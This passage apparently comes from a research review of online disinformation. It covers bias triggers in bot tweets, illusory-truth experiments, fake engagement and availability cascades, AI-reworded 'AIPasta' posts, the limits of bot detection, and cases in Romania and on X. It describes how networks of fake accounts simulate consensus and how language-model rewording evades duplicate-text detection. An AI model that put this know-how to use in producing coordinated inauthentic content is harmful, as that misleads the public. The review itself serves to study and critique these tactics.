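Each *x* stands for one trigger (negativity and emotion are merged into one) and equals 1 if the tweet contains it and 0 if not. Because the outcome is a logarithm, adding *b* to it multiplies the number of retweets by e^*b*, a percentage change of 100 × (e^*b* − 1). Thus a coefficient of −0.29 multiplies retweets by about 0.75, a fall of 25%, and a coefficient of −0.40 multiplies them by 0.67, a fall of a third. Small coefficients can be read almost directly as percentages. For example, a coefficient of 0.05 means a rise of 5.1%.

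Bot tweets with an availability trigger had about a third fewer retweets and up to 28% fewer likes than those without one. Bot tweets with an authority trigger had 25% fewer retweets and 22% fewer likes. Engagement was up to 9% higher for bot tweets in which the account had moved towards the majority view, up to 4% higher for those with negativity triggers, and up to 3% higher for those with confirmation triggers. It was almost the same with or without homophily triggers.

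Most differences among human tweets were negligible, although tweets with authority triggers got more retweets. The thesis reports a 5% rise for availability triggers, but the same sentence gives the fall in bot tweets as 25% instead of a third, so both figures may belong to authority triggers.

The model assumes that the effects of triggers multiply, so it predicts that a bot tweet with both an availability and an authority trigger would get about half as many retweets (0.67 × 0.75) as a similar tweet with neither.

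Ng suggests that people saw the repeated retweets as spam. For authority, Ng points to low trust in officials during the pandemic, when a survey found that only 43.8% of people worldwide trusted their government. Ng also argues that human users probably knew which authorities their followers trusted, whereas bots used a generic list. These explanations are plausible, but the regressions cannot test them because they include no data on what readers thought.

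They also leave out how many followers each account had. An account with a large following will usually get more retweets whatever it writes. Accounts that repeatedly retweet the same post may tend to have few followers, in which case their tweets would get fewer retweets even if nobody minded the repetition.

Accounts spreading misinformation in this period had fewer followers than accounts countering it, according to the University of Southern California Information Sciences Institute's *USC researchers discover fake news spreaders have less followers*, which describes a study of tweets from 2020 and 2021. Ng and colleagues' data seems to contain tweets from both kinds of account, so some of the differences they attribute to triggers could come from audience size.

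Ng reports that nearly all the associations are statistically significant, but with 1.77 million tweets even a tiny difference will be significant. The authority result is also fragile because, if the published share is right, it depends on only about 1,060 bot tweets, and a few unpopular accounts could have posted many of them.

The same team later compared bots and humans in *Appeal and Scope of Misinformation Spread by AI Agents and Humans* (Ng, Zhou and Carley, 2025), using 5.8 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that they classed as misinformation. They scored each tweet on "appeal" (its popularity) and "scope" (how many people it could reach given the author's position in the network). Human tweets tended to score higher on both. Bot tweets scored highest before the vaccines were available, and human tweets were of most concern in the week of the launch.

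The two studies are compatible, since the first compares bot tweets with other bot tweets and the second compares bots with people. But in the second study, bots used more triggers than people and still had less popular tweets, which doesn't fit well with the idea that triggers give bots an advantage. Bots may have done worse because they had fewer followers. If so, their tweets might have been even less popular without the triggers.

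### What operators intended and what readers felt

The hypothesis behind the study was that bot authors use triggers deliberately. The counts are poor evidence for this, partly because the most common trigger in bot tweets was also associated with the largest drop in retweets. An operator who wanted engagement and knew how triggers affected retweets would not have chosen it.

Several explanations are possible. The operators may have misjudged their audience, or they may have wanted to boost the tweet they were retweeting and not cared how their own accounts did. The repetition may also be a by-product of cheap software. Ng observes that repetition, changes of stance and emotional words are easy to implement, which is as consistent with the last explanation as with a deliberate strategy. The thesis describes bots as designed to exploit quick, low-effort reactions, but lists among its limitations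 that an author's true intent is "not directly observable".

Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) also inferred intent from what bots posted in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, a study of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. They used an automated method to label 65,749 accounts as bots and 345,886 as genuine, found that the bots posted similar content, and concluded that the bots were trying to manipulate public opinion. But accounts that repost the same news feed or advertise the same product would also post similar content. Better evidence of intent would come from the operators, such as their instructions to staff, the prompts they give a language model, or records of which messages they tested and kept.

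Counting triggers also does not show whether readers react to them. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights bias triggers on a page and uses a language model to reword them. It defines triggers as patterns in a text that activate biases in readers, so the effect is part of the definition. Its developers checked the software against published benchmarks, which are sets of labelled examples. A good score means that the software finds the same patterns as the people who labelled the examples, and those people were not measuring anyone's beliefs.

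One advantage of this kind of extension over a collection of tweets is that it runs in the reader's browser, so the triggers it finds are in posts that have reached someone's screen. Randomised experiments are still needed to test whether those triggers change anyone's judgement, and psychologists have run many of these on repetition.

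## How repetition affects belief

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer after having met it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated it in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, they showed the same people 60 statements and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few college students would have known the answers. Examples were that lithium is the lightest metal (true) and that the capybara is the largest marsupial (false, as it is a rodent). Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, but did not change for the others.

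Most later experiments follow a simpler design, which Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) describe in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. Participants first read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. After a delay of minutes or weeks, they judge the truth of a second list, half of it old statements and half new. The truth effect is the difference between the average ratings of the old and new statements. Researchers usually choose obscure facts, so that participants have to rely on impressions. Many also change which statements are old and which are new from one participant to the next, so that the difference cannot come from some statements being more believable than others.

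### Two explanations

The most common explanation is that people take ease of reading, or processing fluency, as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber cite findings that, even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood.

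The newer account, referential theory, depends on links in memory between a statement's concepts. "Student" and "teacher" are already closely linked for most people, while "sailor" and "secretary" are not until a statement connects them. On this account, repetition makes a statement seem truer only if the meaning stays the same, so a conflicting claim about the same concepts would not seem truer.

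Both theories predict that repeating a claim can increase belief in it even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found an effect of g = 0.36 for identical wording and 0.63 for reworded statements. The difference could easily be due to chance, because only 16 of their 366 results involved rewording. Operators can now have a language model reword every copy of a message, which the next section examines.

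### When it is reasonable to trust repetition

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that the tendency to believe repeated statements is not a flaw in human reasoning. Their formal model shows that this tendency makes beliefs more accurate when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes.

For example, suppose a source is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and a listener starts with no idea whether a claim is true. After the listener hears the claim once, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1. If the source's mistakes are independent of one another, hearing the claim again raises the odds to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the probability rises from 80% to 94%. If the source is right only 40% of the time, the second hearing lowers the probability from 40% to 31%.

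The calculation holds only if the second message is separate evidence. If it copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A network of fake accounts that copies one text therefore gives readers no new reason to believe it, however many copies they see.

Orchinik and colleagues tested their theory in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people. Repetition increased belief much less when most of the statements were false than when most were true. When most statements were false, repetition had no effect on a majority of participants, and some became less likely to believe statements they had seen before.

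Other evidence suggests that people do not always adjust in this way. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) had 527 people read claims about invented brands. Labels marked most claims as advertising or as the results of scientific studies. Advertising made up 60% of the claims for one group and 20% for the other. Repetition raised truth ratings in both groups, with no sign that the amount of advertising affected the increase. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the share of true statements in a study made no detectable difference to the size of the effect, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference.

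These results may be compatible. Advertising is often exaggerated without being false, so Bell and colleagues' participants had less reason to distrust what they had read before. People may discount repetition when they realise that most of what they are reading is false, but not when they merely have grounds for doubt. Someone scrolling past friends' posts, news and advertisements is probably closer to merely having grounds for doubt.

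### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues report an average effect of g = 0.37 across 182 studies dating from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. They excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so the average describes the effect of a single earlier encounter. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for repeated and new statements, about 64% of the ratings of repeated statements will be above the average for new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

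The average hides large differences between kinds of study. The last column of the table converts each estimate in the same way.

| Condition | g | 95% confidence interval | Repeated-statement ratings above the average for new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 | 64% |
| Plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 66% |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 57% |
| Participants only read or listened at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 68% |
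| Participants judged truth at first sight | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 54% |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 67% |
| Signs that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 76% |
| Signs that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 43% |

The figure for headlines is the most relevant to disinformation, and it is less than half the figure for plain statements. The effect was also close to zero when participants had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it. Bell and colleagues found the same in a second experiment, where the effect disappeared whether participants had seen many advertisements or few. Most people scrolling through a feed probably don't check each post for accuracy, so in this respect the studies in which participants only read the statements may be the better guide.

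When statements came with signs that they were false, repetition made them seem less true on average. This reversal is less certain than the other results because the subgroup averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies. The kind of sign seemed to matter. Telling participants after the reading phase which statements were false produced a strong reversal (g = −1.12), as did marking a source as unreliable (−0.73). Labels on the statements themselves made no reliable difference (0.04). This is discouraging for platforms that label disputed posts, but the result is based on only five effect sizes. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that the label "false" works better than "disputed".

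Campaigns often spread claims that many people find absurd. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) concluded from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition increases belief in all statements, however implausible. Ye and colleagues cite other studies in which repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. Even if Fazio and colleagues are right, almost everyone may still reject an absurd claim after a small increase in belief.

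### Missing studies and missing numbers

The published average would be too high if researchers tended to publish only the experiments that worked. This bias affects small studies most, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Ye and colleagues plotted the size of each effect against its precision and found that small studies with weak or negative results were largely missing. To correct for this, they fitted an equation of the form

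g = *a* + *b* × SE²

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain each result is. The value of *a* is the effect that the equation predicts for a perfectly precise study, and it came to 0.37. This method is less accurate when effects differ widely between studies, as they do here. Many of the original papers also left out figures that the calculation needs. Ye and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviation for 136 of their 366 results, and different assumptions gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44.

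Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) considered these gaps too serious for a meta-analysis of the whole literature, so in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* they catalogued 181 studies instead. Of the 129 that reported an overall test of the effect, 124 (96%) found it. Even if the effect is real, a rate that high would require nearly every study to be large enough to detect it, which is unlikely when some had as few as 12 participants.

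Three-quarters of the 181 studies used trivia, and 85% showed each statement only once before the test. Nearly two-thirds took place in a laboratory or classroom. The evidence is therefore much better on whether seeing an obscure fact once before makes it seem truer than on what happens when someone repeatedly sees a political falsehood online.

### How many repetitions, and how long the effect lasts

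Hassan and Barber tested larger numbers of repetitions in two experiments. Participants saw trivia statements between 1 and 27 times in one session. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen a week earlier | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
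| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The largest gain came from seeing a statement for the second time. In the second experiment, a single earlier viewing raised the average rating by 0.62, and the next 26 viewings together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the number of encounters adds about the same amount. In their second experiment the gains shrank even faster than that, and ratings showed no statistically significant increases after nine repetitions.

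Some caution is necessary because the samples were small and all the statements were true. Participants spent about an hour reading them, so boredom may have affected the results. Outside a trivia test, heavy repetition can make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview that repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them. Readers might be less suspicious if the repeated claims seemed to come from different people.

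The effect also fades over time. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) had British participants sort 64 obscure statements by topic. The participants then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. After a day, a week and a month, they rated another 16 of the sorted statements and another 16 new ones. Repeated statements were rated 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The gap shrank from about half a standard deviation to about a tenth.

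This study is some of the strongest evidence that the effect is real. The analysis included 567 people, and the researchers submitted their plan to the journal for review before collecting the data, which reduces the risk of publication bias. The result also counts against a theory that repetition becomes more persuasive as people forget where they read a statement and start to credit it to a more credible source.

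Neither earlier reviews nor Ye and colleagues found a consistent relationship between delay and the size of the effect. But reviews compare studies that used different statements and tasks, so comparing the same people at different times gives better evidence. The rate of decay may still vary, since Hassan and Barber found a gap of 0.5 to 0.6 points after a week for statements people had seen once before, about twice the gap in the longer study.

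### Whether some people are more susceptible

Repetition affects most people to some extent. In the study that followed participants for a month, 85% gave higher average ratings to repeated statements than to new ones. Studies conflict on who is most susceptible. Some link the effect to age or a preference for careful deliberation, while others find no such connection.

Zajdler and Schnuerch argue that unreliable measurement probably explains much of the disagreement. An experiment estimates each person's susceptibility from a limited number of ratings, so part of the estimate is noise. They express its reliability (how closely two runs of the same experiment would agree about individuals) as

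ρ = γ² / (γ² + 2/*L*)

where *L* is the number of old statements each person rates, with an equal number of new ones, and γ is the true variation between people divided by the noise in one person's ratings. If γ is 0.3, for example, 16 statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.42, and 60 give 0.73. Low reliability makes real connections with age or personality look weaker than they are, and recruiting more people does not fix the problem. Until researchers measure susceptibility better, there is little basis for claims that a campaign could pick out the people most easily swayed by repetition.

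### Repetition in Instagram-style posts

Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, tested the effect with something closer to a real feed. They recruited 165 people online and used obscure German statements, such as the false claim "Women get hiccups more often than men". Participants rated how interesting 52 statements were, spent five minutes on an unrelated task, and then viewed 80 mock Instagram posts. Half the posts contained statements they had just read and half contained new ones. Participants judged each statement true or false and rated their confidence.

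Eighty-three participants saw posts without like counts. The other 82 saw counts that were either high (20,000 to 80,000) or low (500 to 2,000).

The researchers' estimates imply that a typical participant judged about 54% of new statements and 89% of repeated ones to be true. Average confidence rose from about 3.0 to 4.3 on a six-point scale. Showing like counts did not weaken the effect of repetition.

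The size of the count mattered mainly for new statements. Participants judged about 57% of these true when the count was high and 49% when it was low, compared with 55% in the group that saw no counts. A low count seems to have reduced belief more than a high count increased it. Participants judged about 89% of repeated statements true in all three cases. The size of the count also affected confidence less for repeated statements than for new ones. This difference was statistically significant, but the similar difference in truth judgements was not.

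Stump and colleagues also used a model that separates the possible reasons for each answer. They estimated that participants relied on ease of processing for about 74% of repeated statements. When participants did not rely on ease, they relied on likes 3% to 9% of the time. They could recall relevant knowledge for fewer than 1% of statements, because the researchers had chosen facts that hardly anyone knew. In the model that fitted best, participants who had relevant knowledge used it instead of ease or likes. Other researchers have found that knowledge offers less protection. Hassan and Barber cite a study in which repetition made people more likely to believe that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even though this contradicted what they knew.

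The effect in the Instagram experiment is unusually large. The odds that a participant would judge a statement true were 6.94 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones. By a standard conversion, ln(6.94) × √3/π, this is a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the average across studies. The short delay and the obscure statements may explain much of the gap from that average. The experiment also resembled real Instagram use less than its posts suggest, because the posts had no pictures and participants first read the statements as plain text.

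The experiment helps explain why headlines produced a smaller effect in the meta-analysis. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often did not select headlines for ambiguity, so participants could judge them by more than how easy they were to process. They also suggest that the appearance of social media may make people more cautious. The first explanation seems more likely, since trivia produced a very large effect even when it looked like Instagram.

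### Whether campaigns reach the same person twice

All these experiments ensure that participants see a statement at least twice, but a campaign can post a claim thousands of times without anyone seeing it twice. Shafin and Carbunar (2025) studied copied misinformation on Indian Twitter in *Duplicating Deceit*. They started from 433 reports of false claims by AltNews, an Indian fact-checking organisation, and found 7,053 tweets that made the claims, about 16 per report. They then excluded accounts that were private, deleted, suspended or debunking the claims, which left 5,493 accounts.

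Using Botometer, the researchers classified only 44 of these accounts (0.8%) as bots and concluded that real users ran most of the accounts. They counted an account as a bot only if it scored above 0.9 on both of Botometer's measures, a strict rule that avoids false alarms but probably misses many bots. Twitter may also have suspended some of the most obvious bots before the study. Still, even if the rule missed nine out of ten bots, only about 440 accounts (8%) would be automated. People probably ran the great majority, although the study cannot show whether they were paid, working for a party or passing on what they believed.

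In February 2023, Shafin and Carbunar collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each account and looked for near-identical texts. About 515,000 of the 5.07 million tweets they analysed had at least one duplicate in the collection. Most groups of duplicates were small, averaging three tweets, but the largest had 398. Hand searches for 100 of the smaller groups found more than 25 further copies per group from accounts outside the study, so the true numbers were higher.

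The researchers also identified 1,366 accounts that had each posted at least ten of the same texts as another account. Botometer flagged only three of them. Most of the 1,366 accounts belonged to nine communities, six of them mainly aligned with India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party and two with the opposition Indian National Congress. No community combined accounts from opposing parties.

These communities matter because the chance of seeing a claim twice depends heavily on whom a person follows. If there are *n* copies of a claim and each has an independent chance *p* of reaching a particular user, the probability that the user sees at least two is

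1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose there are 16 copies of a claim. A user with a 1% chance of seeing each copy has a 15% chance of seeing the claim at least once, but only a 1% chance of seeing it at least twice. A user who follows many of the accounts that post it, and has a 20% chance of seeing each copy, has an 86% chance of seeing it at least twice. Repetition is therefore likely to be concentrated among people who already follow one side's accounts, and many of them may have believed the claim beforehand.

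Shafin and Carbunar's data and Ng's count of repetition triggers in bot tweets cannot confirm this, because they record posts and not who saw them. Among the duplicated texts, Shafin and Carbunar found 53 groups containing false claims that AltNews had not reported. The 209 tweets in these groups received 128,658 likes and 65,998 retweets. Many people evidently saw them, but the totals don't show whether each person saw one copy or several. Platform records or logs from volunteers' devices could show how often the same person saw a claim and how much time passed between viewings, which matters because the effect of repetition fades within weeks.

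## How fake accounts simulate popularity and agreement

Repetition works only if the same person meets a claim at least twice. An apparent crowd can influence someone who sees the claim once, because the number of likes appears beside the post. Fake accounts can supply that crowd in four steps:

1. Many accounts post a claim, or like and share somebody else's post.
2. The post's counts rise, and its hashtag may enter the platform's list of trending topics.
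3. Ranking systems treat the engagement as a sign of interest and show the post to more people.
4. Those people infer from the count that many others agree. Some add real likes and shares, which raise the count further.

Fake likes matter most early on. Fifty of them make no visible difference to a post with 10,000 real likes, but they take a post from two likes to 52.

Fake popularity can fail to persuade readers at several points. A platform may suspend the accounts before anyone sees their posts, or readers may see a post and ignore how popular it appears. Readers may also think many people believe a claim but not believe it themselves. Psychologists call this estimate of how many others accept a claim perceived consensus, and measure it separately from belief.

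According to Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, readers mistakenly assume that the people behind an engagement count judged the post independently. If one operator controls 5,000 accounts, their 5,000 likes represent a single opinion.

### Availability cascades

The idea that apparent agreement can produce more agreement is older than social media. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) tried to explain why the public sometimes becomes alarmed about minor dangers. They combined Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic with two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people go along with the view that seems dominant because they want approval or fear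 criticism, whatever they think in private.

Either process increases public talk about a danger. The talk makes examples easier to remember, so the danger seems more likely and people talk about it even more. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

In a simple model, the first few responses to a claim can decide all the later ones. Suppose people judge a claim one after another. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and each sees whether earlier people endorsed or rejected the claim. If the first two endorse it, the odds that it is true are 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. A third person whose hunch points the other way still faces odds of 2 to 1 in its favour and endorses it too, as does everyone afterwards. If people follow their own hunch when the evidence is evenly balanced, a false claim will start such a run of endorsements one time in five. The chance rises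 to 47% if an operator secretly controls the first person, and to 100% if the operator controls the first two.

Cascades are less predictable on real feeds. Kuran and Sunstein point out that people with good information of their own may not follow the crowd, and that a cascade may stay within one region or group. Readers who suspect that some accounts are fake will also give early endorsements less weight.

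Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades. Their examples are companies that publicise huge damages awards to build support for changing the law, and environmental groups that publicise apparent disasters. These campaigners may be sincere, and Kuran and Sunstein think they often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Someone who runs fake accounts is a more deceptive availability entrepreneur, because the first people who appear to join the cascade are not real.

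### Experiments with votes and counts

Popular posts may be popular because they are better, so researchers have to assign popularity at random to learn its effect. Lev Muchnik, Sean Taylor and Sinan Aral did this for five months on a news site similar to Reddit. Dizikes (2013) reports in *Views you can use?* that they randomly raised or lowered the ratings of 101,281 comments and compared them with comments left alone.

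The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 5 viewers in 100 would normally have upvoted the comment, between 6 and 7 did. These comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

Artificial downvotes did not have a matching effect. According to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, some users followed the negative vote and others corrected it, so the two reactions cancelled out. On this site, at least, fake votes could promote a comment more easily than bury it.

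The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Taylor adds that the votes led more people to rate comments, but that this does not explain the whole effect, because the same groups of users also became more favourable. Their opinion of a comment had changed, which is different from believing a factual claim.

On many sites, votes also decide who sees a post. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a follow-up by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new Reddit post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. They concluded that platforms needed defences against such manipulation. This kind of experiment measures the combined effect of ranking and readers' judgement, which is what an operator would care about,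 but it cannot easily separate the two.

Avram and colleagues studied how like and share counts affect people's responses to news articles. They built Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed, and collected data from about 8,600 players and 120,000 articles between May 2018 and November 2019. Half the articles came from mainstream outlets and half from outlets that fact-checkers consider unreliable. The game showed a random count of likes and shares, up to a million, beside each article. Players could like, share, fact-check or skip the article, and they earned points for liking or sharing mainstream articles and for fact-checking the others.

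When the engagement count was higher, players liked and shared unreliable articles more and checked them less. Avram and colleagues grouped the articles by the size of the count and found a rank correlation between the count and the rate of liking or sharing of 0.97 for unreliable articles and 0.66 for mainstream ones. A rank correlation describes how consistently two things rise together, so 0.97 does not mean the effect was large. Players were still more likely to fact-check an unreliable article than to endorse it.

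Fakey differs from ordinary browsing because it rewarded players for spotting bad sources. Some players probably used the engagement count as a clue to the right answer, although it was random. The game also recorded what players did with an article, not whether they believed it. Studies that asked about belief found weaker effects. Engagement counts had no reliable effect on the perceived accuracy of news headlines in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions*. Like counts on mock Instagram posts mainly affected judgements of statements that people had not seen before. Popularity signals may therefore change what people do with a post more than whether they believe it.

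### Copied and reworded messages

Operators can also simulate agreement by having many accounts post the same message. Researchers call this CopyPasta when the text is identical and AIPasta when a language model rewords each copy. Readers may realise that identical posts come from one source. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording prevents this.

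Researchers started with about 690,000 tweets from late 2020 that carried the hashtag #StopTheSteal, which promoted false claims of fraud in that year's US presidential election, or #Plandemic, which promoted the false claim that elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. They used software to find copied messages by grouping tweets with nearly identical meanings, then had ChatGPT reword them. The vocabulary of the new versions was 44% more varied, while their similarity in meaning fell by only about 7%.

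In mid-2024, Dash and colleagues recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly assigned each to see copied posts, reworded posts or a control feed. Everyone saw one feed about each campaign. In the copied and reworded groups, seven of the ten posts in each feed carried the campaign's message. After each feed, participants rated from 1 to 6 how true three claims were: the exact claim in a post, the campaign's broad story and a related claim. They also estimated how many people accepted the broad story and said how likely they were to share a post.

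The table shows the estimated differences between the groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | CopyPasta compared with control | AIPasta compared with control | AIPasta compared with CopyPasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Belief in the broad story | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | −0.08 (−0.21 to 0.05) |
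| Belief in a related claim | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Perceived consensus | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Repeating the story in copied or reworded posts did not reliably raise belief in it. Reworded posts made people think that more of the public accepted the story, and copied posts made people less willing to share.

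The consensus effect was small. Its confidence interval implies a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so a random person from the AIPasta group would give a higher estimate than a random person from the control group about 55% of the time. The evidence for the effect is also weak because the table contains ten comparisons with the control group. If these were independent and nothing had any effect, at least one would still be statistically significant about 40% of the time. The drop in sharing after copied posts is much less likely to be due to chance.

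Only AIPasta beat the control group on perceived consensus, but the difference between AIPasta and CopyPasta was not significant, so these results do not show that AIPasta created more of it than CopyPasta did. Dash and colleagues cite earlier work in which one source repeating itself raised perceived consensus about as much as several sources making the same point in different words.

Readers of copied posts and readers of reworded ones felt almost equally strongly that somebody was trying to persuade them, with ratings of 5.14 and 5.20 out of 6. This also casts doubt on the main reason for expecting AIPasta to work better, which was that rewording would hide the coordination and so make readers less likely to feel that way.

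Reworded posts raised both belief in the exact claim and perceived consensus more among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans in the control group already believed the exact claims far more, with an average rating of 3.93 against 2.01 for Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the belief result was barely significant, so the findings need independent replication.

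The experiment might have missed a real effect on belief because most participants thought the claims were false from the start, and many had probably heard them years earlier. It also did not mix old and new statements in one test, as truth-effect experiments usually do. Dash and colleagues think their estimates are probably a lower bound, because real campaigns last longer than one session. But few real feeds devote seven posts in ten to one campaign, so the experiment may have overstated the effect in that respect.

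Rewording may help operators more against software, because platforms can look for duplicate text and rewording makes duplicates harder to find. Dash and colleagues also tried five detectors of AI-written text on the #StopTheSteal posts. The detectors' average accuracy across copied and reworded posts ranged from 51% to 64%, when guessing would give 50%. One detector recognised fewer than 5% of the reworded posts. Investigators can also look for unusually dense links between accounts, although Yang and Menczer noticed these in their 2023 network only after ChatGPT's refusals had exposed it.

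### Whether bots make stories spread

The best-known evidence that bots amplify false stories comes from *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017). The researchers collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 unreliable websites between May 2016 and March 2017. They used the bot-detection tool Botometer to score a random sample of the accounts that had shared these articles, counting scores above 0.5 as bots. By this measure, 6% of the accounts were bots, but they had posted 31% of the tweets. Among the most active sharers, 33% were bots.

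Bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared. They also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted bots as much as they retweeted other people, and articles with more bot tweets had disproportionately more tweets from people.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the early burst helps articles go viral, which would match the mechanism at the start of this section, but their data cannot establish this. A program that automatically posts every new article from a website will always be among the first to share each one, whether or not anyone notices. An exciting story may also attract both bots and people without either causing the other to share it.

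The 6% figure depends on Botometer too. If it caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of humans, only about 18% of the flagged accounts would be bots. Shao and colleagues checked that Botometer was not just giving higher scores to more active accounts, but some of the tweets they attribute to bots probably came from very enthusiastic people.

Later research suggests a smaller role for bots. *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023) cites tentative evidence, from work by Sandra González-Bailón and Manlio De Domenico, that verified accounts matter more than bots during contentious political events. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that in one Twitter study 76% of interactions were between humans and 3% were humans approaching bots. The review still attributes significant influence on elections and public opinion to bots, though counts of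 interactions cannot demonstrate that influence.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. When Shao and colleagues simulated removing accounts from the network, removing the most influential ones reduced the spread most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Bots can therefore produce many of the early posts even if a few prominent people attract most of the audience. This would help explain why bots often mention famous users, since one retweet from such a user could reach more people than thousands of bot posts.

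The role of bots also varies between discussions. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) classified 2.8% of the accounts that shared video links as bots. Verified accounts made up only 0.26%, but this figure counts sharers, not the size of their audiences. In Chile, *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022) found few bots in Twitter discussion of a national referendum, but those on the right-leaning side formed large communities of their own. All this evidence predates paid badges, so "verified" here roughly means "prominent".

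### The TikTok accounts in Romania's election

Suspicion of simulated popularity helped to overturn a presidential election in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November 2024 after campaigning largely on TikTok. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents that described payments to influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later.

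The documents are evidence that the intelligence services believed accounts had coordinated to promote Georgescu. They did not establish who directed the accounts or include the data outsiders would need to check the claim. TikTok's algorithm can show a video to many people who don't follow its author, so coordinated accounts might have boosted the videos at first, and real viewers might then have spread them further. Measuring how much of the audience came from coordinated activity and how much from real viewers would require TikTok's records, and whether the videos changed votes is a separate question.

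### X's takedown of 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Their posts covered electricity prices, strain on the power grid and data-centre companies' profits. Data centres were already controversial, since many Americans do not want them near their homes.

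X did not name the accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Several posts linked to local news about an electricity auction, and others carried AI-generated cartoons. Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers".

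That claim goes a little beyond his evidence, because people can read a post without reacting to it. He also found only some of the 200 accounts, and his search did not cover the other 199,800. But 59 accounts without a single like are unlikely to have made an opinion look popular. X had probably suspended them before they could gain followers.

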